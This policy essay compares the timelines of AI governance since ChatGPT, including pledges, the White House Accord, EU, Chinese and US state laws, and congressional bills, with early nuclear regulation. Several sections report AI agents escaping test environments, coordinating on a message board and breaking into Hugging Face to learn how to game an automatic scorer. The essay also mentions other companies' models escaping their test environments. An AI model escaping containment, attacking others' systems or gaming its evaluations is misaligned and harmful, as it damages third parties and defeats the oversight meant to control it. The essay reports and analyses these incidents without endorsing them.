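Seven companies made the first pledges at the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined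 in September. The signatories meant the pledges to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

That October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers, with similar advice on testing, security and reporting.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Each company promised to publish a plan before the Paris summit, setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough. The sixteen original signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement. Four more companies signed later.

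No earlier pledge had included a promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds, measured its own models against them and could rewrite the plan. Nobody outside the company had a right to check the measurements. The companies attached no penalty to breaking a promise, though a consumer regulator might conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive claim. Whether the companies kept these promises needs a separate count.

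### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

Calls to slow AI development came before the institutes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and many researchers signed it, but no leading company paused.

The proposal came from inside the industry on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His view changed because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because that summer a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face,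 a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Amodei set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs help from governments, partly because rivals may break competition law if they agree to slow down together.

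According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk, who now runs SpaceX and its AI business, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. Berkowitz writes that the executives "vowed to limit themselves", which seems too strong. None of them named a speed or a date, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators, and that it need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

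Some critics doubted the motives behind the essay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the essay was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour, or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the man proposing the slowdown ran the company that was winning the race. The two objections are compatible, because Anthropic could meet Sacks' challenge by slowing down alone without settling Karpf's question about who decides.

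ABC News reports that Amodei likened a limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. He regarded such a limit as the hardest international agreement to reach and a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest, with shared testing before release in between. Nuclear agreements followed a similar order, with the superpowers banning some tests nine years before they capped their launchers.

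In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The essay also outlines legislation that includes speed limits, so two months after proposing voluntary steps, Amodei was asking for compulsory ones. It welcomes moves the White House made during a state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, similar to the hotline Washington set up with Moscow in 1963.

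### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the July 2023 pledge, did not sign. The accord contains less than its title suggests, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

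Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments:

1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies also try to make sure that models do not break into other people's systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
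3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure problems get fixed.

The clause about breaking into systems is a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had got beyond their test environments.

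The companies took on no new legal duties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the document only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

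To carry out the Accord, the administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In American finance, such an organisation can fine or expel brokers, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI version might get similar powers or might only publish advice.

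The Accord originally had no timetable. The task force and the companies agreed one in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company now has to do. By 31 December 2026 it should have:

- formed its internal safety team
- hired an external auditor
- announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

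By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

These deadlines are an improvement on the pledges of 2023 because an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day, whereas it is hard to tell whether a company has shared enough information about risks. But the companies choose their own auditors and write their own minimum standards, and a company that misses a date faces embarrassment at most.

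### The sequence so far

The table counts time from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The nuclear tracks do not fit these items well, so the track column groups them into testing, summits, company pledges and diplomacy.

| Date | Since ChatGPT | Step | Track | Power on the first day | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 8 months | White House commitments | Pledge | None, promises by seven companies | Eight more companies joined |
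| Nov 2023 | 11 months | Bletchley summit | Summit | None, a declaration | Led to three more summits and a scientific report |
| Nov 2023 | 11 months | UK and US institutes | Testing | Could test what companies supplied | Both operating under new names |
| Feb 2024 | 14½ months | Japanese institute | Testing | Could research and advise | Still operating |
| May 2024 | 18 months | Singaporean institute | Testing | Could research and advise | Still operating |
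| May 2024 | 18 months | Seoul summit | Summit | None, two statements | Paris produced no risk thresholds |
| May 2024 | 18 months | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Pledge | None, companies set their own limits | Grew from 16 companies to 20 |
| Nov 2024 | 2 years | Canadian and South Korean institutes | Testing | Could research and test by agreement | Still operating |
| Jan 2025 | 26 months | Indian and French institutes | Testing | Could coordinate research | Still operating |
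| Feb 2025 | 26 months | Paris summit | Summit | None, a statement | US and UK refused to sign |
| Feb 2026 | 38½ months | New Delhi summit | Summit | None, a declaration | Geneva to follow in 2027 |
| Aug 2026 | 45 months | US testing framework | Testing | Voluntary early access, terms secret | Unpublished in early November |
| Sept 2026 | 45½ months | Slowdown proposal | Pledge | None, one firm commitment by Anthropic | Evaluators at work there by November |
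| Sept 2026 | 46 months | Moves towards a US-China hotline | Diplomacy | Incident reports only | Too new to judge |
| Sept 2026 | 46 months | White House Accord | Pledge | None, promises by six companies | First deadlines set in December |

The early dates make the AI record look slightly faster than it was, because several of them mark announcements rather than the start of work. The nuclear table dates the AEC from the day it started work, five months after Truman signed the law. The American AI institute got a director in February 2024 and its first testing agreements that August. If it is dated from those agreements, it arrived 21 months after ChatGPT instead of 11. The British institute's date would move less, since it inherited a working taskforce. The Accord's audits have no comparable date yet, because the companies have not said when an auditor must finish the first one.

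## The AI record: laws that bind developers

By December 2026, developers of frontier AI had binding duties under laws in the European Union, China, South Korea and California, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. By contrast, a company can abandon the White House Accord without breaking any law.

Laws are harder to date than summits. A government proposes a law, legislators adopt it, the duties start later, and the power to punish violations may come later still. For the EU's rules on model developers, the law came 20 months after ChatGPT's release, the duties after 32 months and the penalties after 44.

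### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. The draft would have banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the draft barely touched the companies that build them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled" to change the Act to cover generative models. The European Parliament voted for duties on their developers in June 2023. That autumn the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead, but negotiators settled on binding duties in December.

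The rules then took effect in stages:

- **1 August 2024.** The Act entered into force, with no duties yet for anyone building a model.
- **2 February 2025.** Bans on a few practices began, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways.
- **2 August 2025.** Duties on developers of general-purpose models began. Legislators held back the fines for another year, in the timetable they set out in *Article 113*.
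- **2 August 2026.** The Commission could enforce those duties.
- **2 August 2027.** Developers have until this date to bring older models into line, meaning those on sale before August 2025, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* explains. Many of those models will probably have left the market by then.

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. By default, the "systemic risk" category includes any model trained with more than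 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and ranks the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, can demand documents and arrange independent evaluations with access to a model's source code.

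Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request that a company restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can impose the same fine on a company that withholds information or denies evaluators access. It must hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. A company under scrutiny may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

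No developer needs the Commission's permission to launch a model, though, so its staff would usually be trying to withdraw one that people already use.

The EU has delayed only part of the AI Act. The Commission proposed postponing some of the rules in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legislators rushed the change through so that it would take effect before the old deadline, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it did so by six days. The rules on most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement of those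 rules had begun on 2 August as planned, with a panel of 60 independent experts to advise officials.

The first visible action came in October, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which both companies' models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that officials were preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

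Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*) because of an exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the EU market, so a model that escapes during its developer's own tests may fall outside the law. Bloomberg's sources said such an escape could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is probably stronger for a model already on sale than for one that nobody outside the company has used. If it fails, the Commission will have little power over frontier AI during internal testing, which is when both companies lost control of their models.

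### China and South Korea

China had binding rules on chatbots before the Bletchley summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after the release of ChatGPT. The measures require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to use lawful training data and keep forbidden content out of the answers. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register with the regulator.

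In practice registration works as approval before launch, and officials can have a service suspended afterwards. They cleared the first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, at the end of August 2023. The Chinese government was therefore controlling releases three years before the Commission could fine anyone. But the assessments deal mainly with political and illegal content, much less with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to register it under the Measures.

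South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it covers "high-impact" uses, such as health care, and the labeling of AI-generated content. It also requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised to impose no fines until at least January 2027.

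### The American order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Most of it directed federal agencies to study or write things, but one part bound companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the Commerce Department. Developers had to describe the training, explain how they protected the finished model from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests, but the order didn't restrict what they could release.

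Officials began requiring these reports in January 2024. That September they proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but they never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. A president can issue an order quickly because it needs no vote, but the next president can cancel it just as easily. Congress created the AEC by statute, and it lasted 28 years.

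### State laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, about six months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, Newsom considered the bill too broadly written and not properly based on risk.

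After the veto, state legislators wrote milder bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that they had shifted from making developers liable for harm towards making them disclose what they do. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly one year after vetoing the first, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. They must describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, but they don't need anyone's approval to release it. They must report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of the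 risks from models they use internally, a stage that may fall outside the EU's rules. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 instead of vetoing it, but only after legislators agreed to weaken it. They had introduced the bill in March and passed it in June. Their version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) also attributes the changes to aggressive lobbying by technology companies.

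Hochul signed the final text, which drops the ban on risky releases, on 27 March 2026. Legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. But they also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with authority to write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. This authority may matter more than the fines, because the office can add detail as the technology changes without going back to the legislature.

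Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year. Some duties begin in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers do not have to publish a safety plan or be audited until January 2028. The companies in the White House Accord promised to hire auditors a year earlier than that.

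The same law firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models across the whole country. The standard requires disclosure, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed, so California makes companies produce the evidence for better rules later.

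Verification is the weak part. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

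### Attempts to override the states

While the states were legislating, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. A Senate committee then rewrote it to make compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. In July the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

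On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court.

Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. A draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, says it would have displaced only new state laws on audits, incident reports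 and risk disclosures. The bill would also have let the federal government suspend a model's development or deployment. In September Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would also override state laws.

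House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The three proposals before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance:

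- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would check the models, and there would be no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined this version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing system. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations again doing the checks. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law, since officials had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.
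- **The SAFE AI Act**, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute, limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The limits on improvement resemble the speed limits Amodei asked for in November, except that officials would set them.

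Hashim and colleagues welcome the bills but consider the SAFE draft's timetable its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, while most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not have full powers until September 2028. Even that date is optimistic, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unfinished bills lapse with it, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

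### Older law in court

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits filed in November 2026 are trying to apply older law to frontier AI. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

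California itself sued OpenAI four days later over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Judges already consider foreseeable harm in negligence cases and do not need an AI statute to do so.

If the nonprofits won, a judge could order a halt to development, which no California official can do under SB 53. Such an order looks unlikely, because the court would have to stop much of an industry based on a general consumer law. California's claim is narrower and concerns an attack that actually happened. Both cases were only weeks old in early December.

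### The dates side by side

The last dates in the table are when officials could first punish a developer for breaking the main duties. The table also gives the time from ChatGPT's release to each of these dates.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties start | Penalties possible | Who checks | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Interim Measures | Apr 2023 | July 2023 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 (8½ months) | Internet regulator | Approval before many public launches |
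| US executive order | No draft stage | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2024 (14 months), revoked Jan 2025 | Commerce Department | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Apr 2021, without most of these duties | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 (44 months) | AI Office | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | 2024 | Dec 2024 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 at the earliest (50 months) | Science ministry | Orders to correct violations |
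| California's SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 (37 months) | Emergency office, attorney general | No approval needed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025, amended Mar 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 (49 months) | Financial Services office, attorney general | No approval needed |
| Illinois act | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | Jan 2027, audits Jan 2028 | Jan 2027 (49 months), Jan 2028 for audits (61 months) | Outside auditors, state officials | No approval needed |

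A single legislature could move quickly once it took up a bill. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, close to the seven and a half months Congress spent on McMahon's bill in 1946. But Congress put nearly the whole nuclear industry under one agency's control, while California only required companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

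## Choosing the date to count from

The intervals so far run from Hiroshima for nuclear weapons and from ChatGPT's release for AI. Starting instead from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 would add ten years to every AI interval, and starting from the discovery of fission would add less than that to every nuclear one. Any of these dates can be reasonable, but the comparison is misleading when the two starting points mark different stages of development.

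A date in nuclear history and a date in AI history can match in what scientists knew, what the public knew, or how much harm the technology had done. Hardly any pair matches on all three. The American government built the bomb in secret and revealed it by destroying a city, so public awareness and mass death came on the same day. Hundreds of millions of people were using AI before it had done any comparable harm.

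The table gives the years from each candidate date. "First law" means the US Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, or the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. "First national body" means the AEC (January 1947) or the British AI Safety Institute (November 2023).

| Start date | First law | First national body | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, Dec 1938 | 7.6 years | 8.0 years | IAEA, 18.6 years |
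| First chain reaction, Dec 1942 | 3.7 years | 4.1 years | IAEA, 14.7 years |
| Hiroshima, Aug 1945 | 1.0 year | 1.4 years | IAEA, 12.0 years |
| First Soviet test, Aug 1949 | 3.1 years before | 2.7 years before | IAEA, 7.9 years |
| Deep-learning breakthrough, Sept 2012 | 11.8 years | 11.1 years | EU fines for model developers, 13.8 years |
| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | EU fines, 3.7 years |
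| OpenAI's admission of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July 2026 | 2.0 years before | 2.7 years before | EU fines, 12 days |

### Starting from the science

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium atoms had split. In September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a deep neural network whose error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Funding and research in deep learning, the method behind today's frontier AI, then grew rapidly.

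These two dates are comparable in that each result convinced specialists that a line of work would succeed, years before most people had heard of it. But physicists could also see the danger in fission. They could calculate the energy released, and by early 1939 Leo Szilárd was urging colleagues to keep their results secret. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz reviews, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. The 2012 network labelled photographs, so a legislator who looked at it would have had little idea what to regulate.

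Counting from the science, the first law took 7.6 years for nuclear technology and 11.8 years for AI, a gap of 4.2 years. About three and a half years of that gap come from the time each technology took to reach the public, which was 6.6 years for fission, at Hiroshima, and 10.2 years for deep learning, with ChatGPT. Only the remaining eight months come from the period when legislatures could openly debate either technology.

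The count could also start on 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago turned a theory into a working device by achieving the first chain reaction. The first nuclear law came 44 months later, but the reactor was a military secret, and almost nobody in Congress knew about it for the first 32 of those months. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, is probably a closer match for it than ChatGPT, because GPT-3 was known mainly to specialists. The EU AI Act came 50 months after GPT-3, which makes the nuclear side faster. Pairing the reactor with ChatGPT instead, on the grounds that both turned theory into a working product, would cut the AI figure to 20 months and make AI look more than twice as fast.

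### Starting when the public found out

Hiroshima and the release of ChatGPT are the best starting dates for judging how fast governments work, because ordinary legislators could start to act then. The first American statute came 12 months after Hiroshima, the AEC started work after 17 months, and the IAEA was established after nearly 12 years. The British institute was set up 11 months after ChatGPT's release, the EU AI Act came into force after 20 months, and the European Commission got enforcement powers over general-purpose models after 44 months. If the EU count stops when the law was signed in June 2024, as the count for the American statute does, it falls to 18½ months, which is still longer than the American 12.

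The objection to this pair of dates is that the release of a popular product is hard to compare with the massacre at Hiroshima. Congress in 1946 had seen photographs of a flattened city, so the slower AI law may reflect weaker alarm more than slower government. Work on both laws had also begun before these dates. The European Commission had proposed its Act before ChatGPT's release, and lawyers at the US War Department had drafted the first atomic energy bill by July 1945, weeks before the bombing.

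The same pair of starting dates also allows a comparison at equal ages. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. The same interval from the AI starting date ends on 23 December 2026.

| Age | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | August 1946: US law just signed, UN commission debating rival plans | November 2023: British institute open, American one announced, first summit held, Chinese chatbot rules in force |
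| 2 years | August 1947: AEC at work for seven months, UN commission still divided | November 2024: EU AI Act in force without duties for model developers, six institutes, two summits |
| 4 years | August 1949: AEC in its third year, UN commission deadlocked, no international inspectors, no treaty | December 2026: EU fines possible for four months, laws in force in China, South Korea and California, institutes or equivalents in ten countries, no federal US statute on frontier AI, no international inspectors, no treaty limiting frontier models |

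At four years, AI has a much longer list of institutions, but internationally the two records look similar, with plenty of discussion and nobody with the right to inspect anything. Counting from the scientific breakthroughs instead doesn't change that. December 2026 is 14.2 years after the 2012 breakthrough, and the equivalent date after the discovery of fission is early 1953. By then the AEC had been operating for six years, the United States had tested a hydrogen device, and Britain had become the third nuclear power, but the IAEA would not be founded for more than four years.

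The state of institutions at this age also predicts little about later progress. In August 1949 the prospects for international control were worse than in 1946, yet governments founded the IAEA eight years later. An AI inspectorate would match the IAEA's timing if it opened by November 2034.

### Starting when a rival caught up

The first Soviet test is useless as a starting date for timing American institutions, which already existed by then. It is a better starting date for agreements between rivals, because until 1949 only one side had any bombs to limit. Counting from that test shortens the wait for the IAEA from twelve years to eight and the wait for the first caps on missile launchers from 27 years to 23.

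AI has no clear equivalent of the first Soviet nuclear test, since Chinese companies were building large models before ChatGPT came out. The most likely candidate is January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. The American and Chinese governments made their first moves towards an incident hotline 20 months later. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost 14 years after the Soviet test to agree on theirs. AI seems to be far ahead by this measure, though the American and Chinese governments haven't yet shown that anyone will answer calls on the new line.

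### Starting from harm: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI gave them a set of security puzzles called ExploitGym and tried to isolate the models from the internet. They got out, left each other messages on an improvised board, and broke into Hugging Face.

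According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 puzzles had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the puzzles that came up on the message board. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two organisations that study AI risk, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. They counted 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the puzzles. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get those answers past it. OpenAI found afterwards that its scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

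The attack built up from 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". 21 July is the sensible date to count from, because no government could hold OpenAI to account before then.

| Date | Days since admission | Step | Did the break-in prompt it? |
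|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 0 | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing frontier models | Almost certainly not |
| 23 July | 2 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not the drafting |
| 2 August | 12 | EU enforcement powers begin | No, legislators set the date in 2024 |
| 26 August | 36 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | Yes |
| 12 September | 53 | Amodei proposes a slowdown | Partly |
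| 29 September | 70 | White House Accord | Partly |
| 14 October | 85 | Press reports on the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, along with Anthropic's own incidents |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues OpenAI | Yes |
| 4 December | 136 | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations are near | Yes, along with Anthropic's own incidents |

The first three rows show that this kind of timing can mislead. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) records both bills, but a testing framework takes more than a few hours to write, and the EU's powers would have started on 2 August even if the agents had stayed where they were. Causes are hard to establish for later steps too. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's answer to a series of safety failures. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*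 cites people who told Semafor that the senators who negotiated a bipartisan bill in September were moved largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher.

State officials reacted more directly. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop the tests until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A public interest law group sued OpenAI on the day of the Accord (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to California's complaint, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September and received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). California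 wants an injunction and $2,500 for each violation.

Counting from the break-in for AI and from Hiroshima for nuclear weapons gives surprisingly similar timelines. McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act 136 days after Hiroshima. At the same point after OpenAI's admission, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it. Truman signed McMahon's bill 360 days after Hiroshima, so Congress would have to enact a law by the middle of July 2027 to match that pace.

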